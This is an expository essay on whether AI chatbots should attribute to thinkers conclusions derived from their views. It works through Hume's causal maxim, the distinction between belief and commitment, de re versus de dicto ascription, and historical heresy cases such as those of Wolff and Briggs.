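# Should AI systems extrapolate a thinker's views beyond what the thinker endorses?

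## The question and four kinds of answer

People ask AI chatbots what philosophers, politicians and movements thought, and some also ask what those views imply. A conclusion can follow from a thinker's stated views even if the thinker rejected it or never drew it. If a chatbot supplies that conclusion, the reader may come to believe that the thinker held it. This raises the questions of how far a chatbot may go beyond what the thinker accepted, and to whom it should attribute the conclusions the thinker did not accept.

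Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether David Hume's account of causation logically implies that things can begin to exist without a cause. Hume (1711–1776), a Scottish philosopher, set out the account in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Critics drew their own answer from it during his lifetime. He objected to such readings in 1745 and 1754, and scholars still disagree about whether the 1754 objection was true.

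### What Hume argued

The dispute concerns the causal maxim, the principle that whatever begins to exist must have a cause. In *Why a cause is always necessary*, a short section of the *Treatise*, Hume asked what kind of certainty the maxim has. To demonstrate it, he reasoned, we would have to show that a beginning without a cause is impossible. But the ideas of cause and effect are distinct, and the mind can separate distinct ideas. We can therefore picture an object as absent at one moment and present at the next without adding the idea of anything that produced it. This picture contains no contradiction, so reasoning from ideas alone cannot rule it out, as a demonstration of the maxim would have to.

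He then rebutted earlier philosophers' proofs of the maxim. Samuel Clarke, an English theologian, had argued that a thing without a cause would have to produce itself, and so exist before it existed. Hume answered that this argument assumes the maxim, because someone who says that a thing has no cause is also denying that it caused itself. He concluded that our belief in the maxim must come from observation and experience, but he did not write anywhere in the section that the maxim is false.

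### The Edinburgh charge

In 1744 and 1745 Hume was a candidate for the chair of moral philosophy at Edinburgh. A paper circulated in the city with extracts from his *Treatise* and, at the end, six charges against him. The second was that he held "Principles leading to downright Atheism, by denying the Doctrine of Causes and Effects". Scholars usually attribute the paper to William Wishart, the principal of the university, but Russell (1997), in *Wishart, Baxter and Hume's Letter from a Gentleman*, finds the case inconclusive and suggests the philosopher Andrew Baxter as another possible author.

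Hume says that no one can demonstrate the maxim, and the accuser took this as denying it. Because the maxim is the first step in a well-known argument for a Supreme Cause, the accuser reasoned that denying it removes the argument and so leads toward atheism. The extracts made this reasoning seem more plausible because they included Hume's remark that "any Thing may produce any Thing", which looks alarming by itself. *What Hume Really Thought about Causation* (Millican, 2019) quotes the remark as it appears in the *Treatise*, where it concerns what we could settle "without consulting experience". The remark is also about which causes go with which effects, and leaves open whether anything lacks a cause altogether.

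Hume was living near St Albans when a supporter sent him the paper. He wrote his reply in one morning, without a copy of his own book, and his friends printed it on 21 May 1745 as *A Letter from a Gentleman to His Friend in Edinburgh*. In it, he posed as a third party defending "the Author". He answered the second charge by saying that the Author had never denied the maxim and had only placed it among truths that rest on "moral evidence", meaning evidence from experience, with the truths that all men must die and that the sun will rise tomorrow. Even if the Author had denied it, Hume argued, arguments for God from the order of nature would keep their full force. Among the more abstract arguments, the denial would weaken only Clarke's and leave Descartes's intact.

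His last, more general point was that readers should always distinguish a man's "positive and avowed Opinions" from the "Inferences which it may please others to draw from them". Such inferences belong to the people who draw them, and the author "may refuse" them "if he thinks proper".

This did not save his candidacy. According to James Fieser's editorial note to the *Letter*, 12 of the 15 Edinburgh ministers the town council consulted voted against him. Party politics also counted heavily in the contest, so one bad inference does not fully explain why Hume lost the chair. In June Hume wrote to his friend Henry Home that Wishart had faced a dilemma. Wishart could "draw Heresies from my Principles by Inferences & Deductions", which Hume thought would never persuade the ministers and council, or he could use Hume's own words and twist them.

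The accuser fairly inferred that Hume's principles undercut Clarke's proof, and Russell notes that Hume more or less granted this in his reply. But the accuser misstated the cited pages in claiming that Hume denies that beginnings have causes.

### The letter to John Stewart

Nine years later, John Stewart, professor of natural philosophy at Edinburgh, ascribed the same view to Hume, that something may "start into being without a cause". Hume wrote to him in 1754 that he had "never asserted so absurd a Proposition" and had maintained only that our certainty of its falsehood came "neither from Intuition nor Demonstration; but from another Source".

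The philosopher David Stove thought this seemingly decisive denial was untrue. In *Hume, The Causal Principle, and Kemp-Smith*, Stove (1975) distinguished three senses of "possible", each stronger than the last. In the weakest, a claim does not contradict itself. In the second, it is also consistent with every observation anyone could make. In the strongest, no observation makes it any more or less probable either. Stove concluded that, on Hume's published account, the falsity of the causal maxim is possible in all three senses. For Stove, to say that something "might" begin without a cause is to say that this is possible, so Hume had asserted what he told Stewart he had never asserted.

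One reply, *Hume's Letter to Stewart*, appeals to the ordinary use of "might". A person left behind to deal with "any problem that might arise before we get back" has to deal only with the problems that occur, not prepare for every conceivable one. If Hume used "might" this way, he was denying that he had ever said that things *do* arise without causes, and most of the conflict with his books disappears. A second reply, *In Defence of Kemp Smith*, places Hume in a long tradition of sceptics who attacked arguments but not everyday beliefs. On this view, experience causes us to hold the maxim, and Hume never offered it as a premise in a proof.

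The first reply seems the more natural reading, partly because Hume had said much the same in 1745, when he compared the maxim to the belief that the sun will rise. That belief is about what happens, and one can hold it firmly while granting that a sunless morning involves no contradiction. Still, both statements are Hume's accounts of himself, and he wanted the approval of fifteen clergymen when he wrote the 1745 one.

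### Five terms

A person *endorses* a claim when they accept it, in words or by clear conduct. Hume endorsed the claim that our belief in the causal maxim comes from experience, because he wrote it in the *Treatise*.

Premises *entail* a conclusion when the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. For example, if whatever begins has a cause, and the universe began, then the universe has a cause. A person can doubt either premise but cannot consistently accept both and reject the conclusion.

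A *derived claim* is a conclusion that someone other than the thinker draws from the thinker's stated views, whether the inference is good or bad. An example is the accuser's claim that Hume's treatment of causes leads to atheism. Whether a thinker is committed to the claims that are well inferred is a separate question from whether he believes them.

An *attribution* is a statement that a named person or group holds, said or would say something. "Hume held that nobody can demonstrate the causal maxim" is a correct attribution.

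A *misattribution* is an attribution that the record does not support, including a derived claim presented as a view the thinker held. For example, "Hume taught atheism in the *Treatise*" presents his accuser's inference as Hume's own teaching. A small change of grammar can have this effect. "Hume's principles weaken Clarke's proof" describes a consequence, but "Hume set out to weaken the proofs of God" ascribes an aim, and in 1745 Hume objected specifically to having that aim ascribed to him.

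### Four ways to answer the request

A chatbot could answer the user's question about Hume in at least four ways. The sample sentences below are invented, including the one in Hume's voice.

| Kind of answer | What it offers | One sentence on Hume |
|---|---|---|
| Report | What the thinker said | "Hume argued in the *Treatise* that nobody can demonstrate that every beginning has a cause, and in 1754 he denied ever asserting that anything might arise without one." |
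| Derive | What follows, in the model's own name | "If whatever we can conceive is possible, then I would conclude that a beginning without a cause is possible in the sense that it involves no contradiction." |
| Reconstruct | The thinker's position at its most coherent | "On its most coherent reading, Hume's position is that everything has a cause and that we know this through experience, without any proof from ideas alone." |
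| Simulate | An answer in the thinker's voice | "I never doubted that whatever begins has a cause; I doubted only that the metaphysicians had proved it." |

All four sentences are defensible, and they leave a reader with rather different impressions. They also go wrong in different ways.

A report of a thinker's views depends on which texts count as stating them. Hume came to regard the *Treatise* as a "juvenile" work. McRobert (2005), in *How Hume Became a Sceptic*, quotes the notice Hume attached to his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, in which he asked that the later pieces "may alone be regarded as containing his philosophical sentiments and principles". A report that draws only on the *Treatise* can describe it accurately and still present it as Hume's settled view, even though he had asked readers to set it aside.

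To derive is to give an argument, and a reader can check the argument without settling what Hume privately believed. Hume said that we can conceive of a beginning without a cause. He also wrote, in a line that Millican quotes, that "whatever we conceive is possible, at least in a metaphysical sense". It follows that a beginning without a cause is metaphysically possible, but not that such beginnings happen or that anyone should expect one. If a model drops the words "in a metaphysical sense", its conclusion is no longer the one Hume's premises entail and is close to the one he called absurd. The derivation also doesn't make its conclusion true. Mary Shepherd, a later critic of Hume, held that the maxim that every beginning has a cause is demonstrable after all, as Cruz (2024) explains in *Shepherd's Case for the Demonstrability of Causal Principles*. She could have accepted that the conclusion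 follows from Hume's premises while rejecting those premises.

Reconstructing a thinker's views involves choosing which passages to treat as central. Millican reads Hume as a convinced determinist, someone who thinks that causes fix everything that happens. His evidence includes Hume's denials that real chance exists, his rule that the same cause always produces the same effect, and the letter to Stewart. Millican adds that Hume's basis for this conviction is unclear. An interpreter has to supply a basis or leave the conviction unexplained, and if the interpreter supplies one, some of the resulting position is the interpreter's own work. Stove, who set the letter aside as unreliable, would reconstruct a more sceptical Hume from many of the same books.

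Simulation mixes the other three kinds of answer without labeling which is which. The sample sentence in the table stays near the 1754 letter, but a reader can't tell, because a first-person sentence looks the same whether it is a paraphrase, an inference or an invention. The choice of source also matters. Hume professed in the 1745 *Letter* that the order of the universe obliged him to infer "an infinitely perfect Architect", but near the end of the first book of the *Treatise* he described himself as lost in doubt and ignorance. A chatbot could imitate Hume fluently from either text, and the two imitations would give a believer very different advice.

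### What a language model is

A chatbot runs on a language model, a computer program that developers train on an enormous amount of text. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing a text. The finished model consists of these numbers and does not contain a library of sentences labeled by author.

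This is why a model can blend a thinker's words with other people's words about the thinker. Hume's name appears close to the word "cause" in sentences by Hume, by his accusers and by two and a half centuries of lecturers. If commentators have often repeated that Hume denied causation, a model may be more likely to produce that claim than the qualified sentence he wrote once in a private letter. His own *Letter* adds to the problem because he printed the whole accusation before he answered it. A text that libraries catalogue under his name therefore contains the statement that the Author maintains universal scepticism, and pages of clipped extracts from the *Treatise*. Many chatbots can now find and read sources while answering, which helps if the model attributes each statement to the right speaker.

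Hume's accuser had to pass a paper from hand to hand in one city. A single AI model answers questions from a vast number of people, so if it tends to turn "Hume said nobody can prove it" into "Hume denied it", the error will recur in many separate conversations with readers, most of whom will not check the *Treatise*. A textbook error also reaches many readers, but they all see the same sentence, and a reviewer can point to it in print. A chatbot words the error slightly differently each time, in private, so the pattern is harder to notice. A developer who corrects the tendency, through training or written rules, corrects it for all of the model's readers at once.

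## Believing, being committed, and disowning a conclusion

A person can believe some premises and not believe what they entail. Suppose a visitor learns from a plaque that a hall has 37 rows of 43 seats. That makes 1,591 seats, but he probably has no opinion about the total until he multiplies. If a guide tells him before then that the total is 1,519, he may believe it. It would then be wrong to say he thinks the hall has 1,591 seats, even though that follows from what he believes about the rows.

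### Why belief falls short of entailment

The standard logic of belief has trouble with the visitor. The logician Jaakko Hintikka set it out in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes as the field's foundational text. Hintikka used possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might be. In his model, a person believes a claim if it is true in every world compatible with their beliefs. Suppose Ann believes P, and P entails Q. Q is true in every world where P is true, so it is true in every world compatible with Ann's beliefs, and in the model she believes Q. By the same definition, she also believes every theorem of mathematics, since theorems are true in all worlds. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

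Hintikka knew that nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. He took his rules to show which combinations of statements a person can defend, and made no claim about how the person actually thinks. If Ann asserts P and denies Q, a critic who can prove Q from P can oblige her to give up either the assertion or the denial. On that reading, the logic describes what Ann is committed to, which may be very different from what she believes.

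Robert Stalnaker, an American philosopher, accepted the awkward result in *Inquiry* (1984) and tried to explain it away. For Stalnaker, to believe something is roughly to be disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if the belief were true. On this view, two claims that are true in exactly the same possible worlds count as one belief. The thesis *In Defence of Logical Omniscience* sets out Stalnaker's two explanations of why people still have to work things out. The first is that they may lack information about words. The visitor to the hall already knows the fact, and lacks only the information that the numeral "1,591" expresses it. The second is that a person's dispositions to act are not all connected, and reasoning connects them.

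David Lewis, another American philosopher, gave an example of the second kind from his own life. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he relied on them on different occasions, and for a while he never had to consider all three together.

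Stalnaker also raised a case closer to the questions people ask chatbots. In 1700 William III believed that England could avoid a war with France. Avoiding a war entails avoiding a nuclear war, yet it would be strange to say William believed that England could avoid a nuclear war with France, because he had no concept of one. Many questions about dead thinkers also contain a concept the thinker never had.

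Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that philosophers had confused implication with inference. Implication is a relation between claims, while inference is a change in what a person believes. In one of Harman's examples, Mary believes that if she looks in the cupboard she will see a box of Cheerios. She looks, and there is no box. Her belief and the fact that she is looking together imply that she sees a box of Cheerios, but she should drop the belief instead of concluding that she sees one. Harman added that most harmless implications are not worth drawing either. Anyone who believes P could go on to infer "P or Q", "P or R", and so on without end, but this would only clutter their mind.

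Someone who believes P and then sees a proof that Q follows from it might accept Q, or might find Q so implausible that they give up P. In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit showed that some attractive principles about population favour an enormous number of people with lives barely worth living over a smaller number with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and looked for a way to avoid it. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö considered much the same reasoning and accepted the conclusion. A chatbot that predicts what a thinker "would have to say" is guessing whether they would have accepted the conclusion or given up a premise.

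### The preface paradox

In the cases so far, the thinker has failed to notice something. David Makinson's short paper *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) describes a thinker who notices everything and still declines a conclusion. An author has checked and believes every statement in their book. In the preface, the author sensibly admits that the book probably contains mistakes. The statements together entail that the book has no mistakes, but the author believes it has some.

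With numbers, the author looks quite reasonable. Suppose the book makes 100 claims, each with a 99 percent chance of being true, and suppose they are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. The chance that all 100 are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

That is about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one error is about 63 percent. An author who makes 69 such claims is slightly more likely than not to have made at least one mistake.

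The chance that the whole book is right depends heavily on how its errors overlap. It would be 99 percent if the claims were either all true or all false, and could in principle be zero if no two claims were ever false together. Real books are somewhere in between, since claims that rest on the same source or assumption tend to be wrong together.

The same arithmetic applies to a long derivation from someone's views. If a thinker holds each of an argument's five premises with 90 percent confidence, and the premises are independent, their confidence that all five are true should be about 59 percent (0.9⁵). If the premises aren't independent, it could reasonably be as low as 50 percent. The conclusion might be true for some other reason, but holding the premises with this much confidence doesn't commit the thinker to any more confidence in the conclusion than that. A reader who says "you believe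 all five, so you must believe the conclusion" is treating each premise as if the thinker were certain of it.

Some philosophers disagree. They think that believing something outright is more than assigning it a high probability, and that a person who believes P and believes Q ought to believe "P and Q". Even if they are right, it follows only that the author has to resolve the conflict between the preface and the rest of the book, not that the author already believes the book has no errors.

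### Commitment

Still, if a reviewer shows that claims 12, 40 and 77 cannot all be true, the author owes it to readers to give up at least one of them, and not just reply that everybody makes mistakes.

Philosophers say that a person has a *commitment* to a claim when they must either accept it or give up or revise something they have said, whether or not they believe the claim. The modern theory of commitments comes largely from the study of debates. In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin imagined that each speaker in a discussion has a *commitment store*, a public record of the statements they have asserted or agreed to and not withdrawn. Keeping this record doesn't require knowing what the speaker believes. The speaker may not believe every statement in it, and the statements may conflict.

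Suppose a senator says that the state should never restrict what newspapers print. An opponent asks whether newspapers sometimes print the positions of troops in wartime, and she agrees. She has now accepted two statements that together entail that the state should not stop a newspaper from printing troop positions. She has never said this, and when her opponent puts it to her, she says she doesn't believe it. He can't add it to the statements she has accepted, but he can insist that she resolve the conflict between those statements and her denial. The obvious repair is to change "never" to "hardly ever".

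Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe refined this picture in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They separated assertions, which a speaker must be ready to defend, from concessions, which a speaker grants for the sake of the discussion and need not defend. The senator's remark about what newspapers print was a concession. They also allowed that people have "dark-side" commitments, unstated background positions that the speaker may not be aware of and that a good discussion reveals. In their account, a speaker can usually retract a statement, but if her other statements still imply it, the other side may demand that she resolve the conflict.

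Dark-side commitments are useful because everyone relies on assumptions they have never voiced, so a slate of only explicit statements leaves out much of a person's position. They are also somewhat dangerous because an interpreter may add the wrong ones. In a live debate the speaker can object. Hume can't, and neither can a living philosopher who isn't present when a user discusses their views with a chatbot.

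### From whose premises?

An interpreter usually has to combine a claim with other claims to work out what it commits someone to. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom distinguished two sources for those other claims. A *de dicto* ascription ("about what is said") uses premises that the thinker would accept, while a *de re* ascription ("about the thing") uses premises that the interpreter holds true, whether or not the thinker accepts them.

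In Brandom's courtroom example, a defence lawyer calls a witness trustworthy. The prosecutor, convinced the witness is a pathological liar, can report that the lawyer believes *of a pathological liar* that he is trustworthy. This report is correct if the prosecutor is right about the witness. But saying "the lawyer believes that pathological liars are trustworthy" would wrongly attribute a foolish belief to the lawyer.

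The same thing happens in the history of ideas. In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated mercury oxide and collected a gas in which candles burned brightly. He took it for air without phlogiston, a substance that chemists of the time thought burning things released. A historian can write the same sentence in two ways:

- *De dicto*: "Priestley believed that the gas he had collected was air without phlogiston."
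- *De re*: "Priestley believed of oxygen that it was air without phlogiston."

Both sentences are true. Priestley would have agreed with the first but objected to the second, because "oxygen" was a word from Antoine Lavoisier's rival theory, which Priestley rejected until he died. His objection would not make the second sentence false, since the gas was oxygen. That sentence is true partly because of Priestley and partly because of modern chemistry.

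Dropping the "of" from "Priestley believed of oxygen that it was air without phlogiston" misrepresents him. "Priestley believed that oxygen is air without phlogiston" suggests that he thought in Lavoisier's terms and used them badly. "Priestley believed that an element was a kind of treated air" is worse, as it turns a reasonable mistake into a silly one. Language models easily produce such sentences because modern writers routinely describe old theories in modern vocabulary.

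In *Tales of the Mighty Dead* (2002), Brandom defended both ways of reading past philosophers. With a *de re* reading, an interpreter can work out what follows from a thinker's claim given facts the thinker didn't know, which is often what a reader wants. But the interpreter's premise is inside a noun phrase, where the reader may not notice it. If the prosecutor is wrong about the witness, the sentence about the lawyer is also wrong, and a listener who trusts the prosecutor will blame the lawyer. Stating the premise separately ("he trusted this witness, who I think was lying") takes a few more words but lets the listener judge it.

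### What a disavowal settles

A *disavowal* is a person's explicit denial either that they hold a claim or that it follows from what they hold. There is a good argument that the person has special authority over only one of these denials.

The argument starts from how people know their own minds. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you look at the sky, whereas another person would have to study your behaviour for signs of the belief. Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), went further, arguing that in answering you are partly making up your mind. When a person who understands Q considers it and sincerely rejects it, the rejection is part of their outlook and doesn't merely describe it, which is why other people normally defer to it.

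Whether Q follows from P depends on P, Q and the rules of logic, so anyone can check it, and the person who first asserted P may be good or bad at checking. If a speaker says "I don't believe Q", that should normally settle whether they believe it, but the claim "Q doesn't follow from anything I've said" should be judged by the reasons given for it.

Speakers have some authority over what they meant, though not over logic, and what they meant determines what the premises are. Quentin Skinner's rule about what a past author can have meant rests on a related idea. If the senator explains that by "restrict" she meant banning a newspaper in advance, the conclusion about troop positions changes, because the state could still prosecute the editor afterwards. Her explanation deserves more weight if she gave it before anyone raised the awkward case.

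Does the argument still hold if the thinker is simply confused? The German logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system in which he hoped to derive arithmetic from logic. One of its axioms, Basic Law V, in effect allowed any condition to define a collection. In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the condition "is not a member of itself". If the collection of everything that meets this condition is a member of itself, it fails the condition, so it isn't a member. If it isn't a member, it meets the condition, so it is. The axiom therefore entailed a contradiction.

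From the day he adopted the axiom, Frege was committed to the contradiction that some collection both is and isn't a member of itself, but he never believed it. It would be absurd to write that he held this view, and just as wrong to say that he wasn't committed to it because he would have denied it. Frege saw at once that he was committed to it, told Russell that he was thunderstruck, and added an appendix to his second volume with a weaker axiom. He believed that the new axiom was safe, but logicians later showed that this repair failed too.

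An attribution to a thinker who has changed their mind mainly needs a date. In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states are like the states of a computer program, defined by what they do rather than what they are made of. In *Representation and Reality* (1988) he argued against his own proposal. It is still accurate to say that he held the view in 1967, but by 1988 "Putnam thinks the mind is like a program" was a misattribution. Commitments need dates too, because a thinker who has withdrawn a premise is no longer committed to what it entails.

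Thinkers sometimes claim instead that they never held the view at all. Their authority is much weaker here because the claim is about the past. Memory can fail, and anyone can read the old texts, which is why Stove could test Hume's letter to Stewart against Hume's books.

### Denials that may be insincere

The argument for deferring to disavowals assumes that the speaker is sincere, and some speakers are not. Leo Strauss, a German-American political philosopher, argued in *Persecution and the Art of Writing* (1952) that authors who feared punishment often hid unorthodox teachings beneath an orthodox surface and left clues for careful readers, such as blunders too crude for such able writers. Some authors certainly did hide their views. But able writers also make real blunders, and a reader determined to find a secret doctrine will take them for clues.

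The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *18th Century German Philosophy Prior to Kant* describes a plainer case. Friedrich Wilhelm Stosch, a former court secretary in Brandenburg, published *The Concord of Reason and Faith* anonymously in 1692, falsely giving Amsterdam as the place of printing. In it he denied that reason gives any ground for believing in the soul's natural immortality. The authorities seized and burned the copies, made Stosch identify himself, arrested him and appointed a committee to investigate. In 1694 he publicly retracted the book. We can infer very little from the retraction about what Stosch believed, because he would have had to sign it whether or not he meant it.

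Coded speech is different because the message is public and only its meaning is hidden. Neo-Nazis use the number 88 for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. A man with 88 in his username who says he was born in 1988 is probably telling the truth. If he also posts other symbols from the same movement, and people in the movement greet him as one of their own, his explanation is much less credible.

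A speaker can also retreat to a safer claim. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this the "motte and bailey" in 2005, after medieval castles with a pleasant courtyard and an ugly but defensible tower. For example, a lecturer might claim that scientific facts are social inventions. When a physicist objects, the lecturer says he only meant that scientists have to agree on their terms. One such exchange shows careless wording at worst. But if he repeats the bold version in next week's lecture, there is reason to doubt his explanation.

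To decide whether to believe a denial, it helps to compare how likely the person would be to issue it if they held the view and if they didn't. A threat can make a denial nearly worthless as evidence, because it can make people who hold the view almost as likely to deny it as people who don't. To use invented figures, suppose a historian thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an author was an atheist, and that 95 percent of non-atheists would deny the charge if accused. In a tolerant country, perhaps only 10 percent of atheists would deny it, so a denial would lower the historian's estimate to about 3 percent. Where atheism means prison, perhaps 90 percent of atheists would deny it, so a denial would lower the estimate only to about 19 percent.

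The denial doesn't raise the estimate in either country, though people who suspect concealment often reason as if it did ("of course he'd say that"). A motive to lie only stops the denial from counting as evidence against the accusation. The historian is therefore back at 20 percent and would need a different kind of evidence to go higher.

Private papers are probably the best such evidence. Isaac Newton conformed outwardly to the Church of England, but in unpublished manuscripts he argued at length against the doctrine of the Trinity. He also had good reason to keep quiet. Cambridge expelled William Whiston, his successor as professor, in 1710 for holding similar views openly. An interpreter may also have reason to doubt a denial if the speaker's conduct conflicts with it, if the speaker keeps returning to a bold claim after disowning it, or if the intended audience consistently takes the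 denial to be insincere. Without any such evidence, the interpreter has only a suspicion. The fact that Q follows from what someone said is poor evidence that they secretly believe it, for the reasons that Frege and the visitor to the hall illustrate.

### Christian Wolff and the deserting soldiers

Christian Wolff (1679–1754) taught at the Prussian university of Halle and was the most influential German philosopher between Leibniz and Kant. He held that everything has a sufficient reason, and he concluded that all events are certain. He also favoured Leibniz's doctrine of *pre-established harmony*, which says that the soul and the body do not act on each other. Each runs through its own series of states, and God has arranged in advance for the two series to match. Wolff thought all this was compatible with freedom. On his account, people act freely when they choose, from their own motives,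 what pleases them most.

Wolff's colleagues in theology were Pietists, members of a Lutheran movement that stressed personal conversion. Joachim Lange, his ablest critic among them, argued that Wolff's principles turn the soul into an automaton and the world into a chain of fated events. Goldenbaum explains in *Who Was Afraid of Wolff's Psychology?* that the theologians wanted the soul to move the body directly because they thought free choice and full responsibility depended on it.

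The quarrel became public in July 1721, when Wolff gave a speech praising the moral philosophy of Confucius. Lange then wrote a hostile report on Wolff's metaphysics, which the theologians sent to Berlin. Wolff answered it. In late October 1723 the government set up a commission to investigate the charges, but King Friedrich Wilhelm I did not wait for it. He asked August Hermann Francke, the leader of the Halle Pietists and a trusted adviser, for a summary of Wolff's errors. Dyck's *Early Modern German Philosophy (1690–1750)* dates the king's order exiling Wolff to 8 November. The order reached Halle on 12 November and gave Wolff 48 hours to leave Prussia or be hanged.

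According to a famous story, the king acted because he feared his soldiers would desert. The story has some support in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which relies here on a 2001 study by Beutel. It reports that someone explained the dangers of Wolff's philosophy to two generals visiting Halle, and that word of the threat then reached the king. The specific claim was that pre-established harmony justified desertion. Popular versions usually cite fatalism instead, which was Lange's broader charge.

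The critics presumably reasoned that if the soul does not move the body, a soldier's legs carry him away from his regiment because of earlier states of his body. He could not have stopped them, so it is unjust to punish him. Wolff accepted the starting point, or something near it. The rest of the argument needs another premise, that nobody deserves punishment for an act unless his soul could have intervened to prevent it, and this was Lange's view of responsibility, not Wolff's. In Brandom's terms, the critics were entitled to report *de re* that Wolff believed, of a doctrine that in their opinion excuses deserters, that it was probably true. But the king seems to have heard that Wolff's philosophy excused deserters.

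The German word for this way of arguing is *Konsequenzmacherei*, roughly "consequence-mongering". It means drawing odious conclusions from what a person says and then holding the person responsible for those conclusions.

The familiar account, which makes Lange the villain, comes largely from histories by devoted followers of Wolff, and recent scholars take Lange's objections more seriously. Whether freedom is compatible with a world in which every event has a sufficient reason is still an open question, and Lange was entitled to argue that it isn't. If he was right, Wolff was committed to fatalism. Even then, Wolff would not have been a fatalist in the sense of believing that choices make no difference, and he certainly did not tell soldiers to go home.

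Wolff's later statements show how hard it is to read a thinker under threat. In 1724, writing from his new post at Marburg, he played down the importance of pre-established harmony for his system. The historian Eric Watkins took this as a move away from Leibniz. Goldenbaum objects that Watkins ignores the politics, and that Wolff, just driven out of Prussia, had every reason to soften his language. But Goldenbaum also notes that Wolff had already said in the *German Metaphysics*, the book that Lange attacked, that he at first meant to leave the doctrine out because nobody could demonstrate it. That earlier remark carries more weight than the one from Marburg, and it suggests that his caution was at least partly real.

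The king came to regret his haste. He invited Wolff back in 1733, without success, and lifted the ban on Wolff's books in 1734. A royal commission later found Lange's accusations baseless, in June 1736 according to Goldenbaum and in 1737 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Wolff returned to Halle in December 1740 under the next king. In the meantime he had published a refutation of Spinoza, whose name stood for atheism and immorality all over Europe. Lange had tried to link Wolff to Spinoza's doctrines. Dyck points out that Wolff refused to attack Spinoza for bad motives or for the supposedly harmful consequences of his views, and traces this restraint directly to how Lange had treated Wolff.

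### The Craighead ruling

A century later, an American church wrote a rule against what had happened to Wolff. Thomas Craighead was a Presbyterian minister near Nashville whose opinions few of his neighbours shared. His synod, a regional church court, suspended him in 1811, and the General Assembly, the church's highest court, restored him in 1824, shortly before he died (Tennessee Encyclopedia, *Thomas Brown Craighead*).

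The Assembly's reasoning is recorded in its minutes for 1824. Charles Augustus Briggs, a professor at Union Theological Seminary in New York, quoted the passage at length in *Response to the Charges and Specifications* when he faced heresy charges of his own in 1891. As he quotes it, the Assembly held that "no man can rightly be convicted of heresy by inference or implication". It said a court must not charge the accused with holding even "those consequences which may legitimately flow from his assertions", because "Many men are grossly inconsistent with themselves".

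The Assembly, a church court, in effect distinguished between belief and commitment. It said that it is right to argue against false opinions by tracing their consequences, but that "it is not right to charge any man with an opinion which he disavows". Under this rule, Lange could have published all his arguments but could not have used them to convict Wolff of fatalism.

The Assembly had a separate rule for ambiguous words. If an expression has both a heretical and an innocent sense, the court should adopt the innocent one, because only the speaker knows which he meant and he has a right to explain himself. The court thus deferred to the speaker about meaning, the only matter on which a speaker's authority affects what follows from his words.

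The ruling is too generous as a rule for finding out what people believe, because it takes every disavowal at face value. Stosch could have used it to keep his post while still holding the views he disavowed. It makes better sense as a rule for punishing people. The Assembly evidently thought that ruining an honest man over somebody else's inference was worse than letting a heretic go on preaching after an insincere denial. Somebody who is only writing about a thinker may weigh the two errors differently, though a false report can also do damage that the thinker has no chance to repair.

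Briggs used the ruling to go through the charges against him almost word by word. He had said in a public address that people "are influenced by their temperaments and environments" in how they approach God, but the prosecutors wrote that temperament and environment "determine" it. He had said that Cardinal Newman did not find certainty through the Bible, but the prosecutors charged him with saying that for some people the Bible was not sufficient for salvation. In a third charge, they left out a qualifying clause about the details of Old Testament prophecy. Each of these small changes attributed to him an opinion he rejected.

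When the prosecutors said Briggs taught that Moses did not write the first five books of the Bible, he replied that he did teach this and firmly believed it. If it was an offence, he wrote, they should charge him with it directly and show which church doctrine it contradicted.

The prosecution conceded that its charges had to rest on Briggs's explicit words, but claimed a right to point out what those words implied, to show how serious his errors were. That was within the letter of the 1824 ruling, since the Assembly had allowed critics to trace consequences in argument. But it also put those consequences back before the people who would vote on Briggs. The General Assembly suspended him from the ministry in 1893.

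## When a conclusion follows from someone's views

Briggs's prosecutors claimed a right to point out what his words implied. But someone who draws a surprising conclusion from a thinker's words usually has to add an *auxiliary premise*, a claim that the conclusion needs but the thinker did not state.

### Premises nobody stated

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an *enthymeme*. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give an example: the weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella. The conclusion doesn't follow logically until the listener supplies the missing premise, "if the weather report predicts rain, you should take an umbrella".

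Adding an assumption can make any argument valid, even an absurd one. For example, Hume's account of causation entails that ministers should wear green hats if we add the assumption "if Hume is right about causation, ministers should wear green hats". So it means very little to say that a conclusion follows from a thinker's views "with some further assumptions" until we know what the assumptions are and whether the thinker shares them.

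An argument's missing premise can be a fact about the subject or a rule that connects the stated premises to the conclusion. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) includes this distinction in its formal definition. The rules are easier to overlook. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) had the language model DeepSeek v3.2 fill the gaps in short arguments. One argument went from "Landfills also produce a lot of odor" to "Landfills are bad for handling our trash", and the model added "Odor is a negative environmental impact". The argument still needs a rule such as "any method with a negative environmental impact is a bad way to handle trash", which would probably count against incinerators and recycling plants too. Someone who complains about the smell of landfills may not accept a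 rule that broad.

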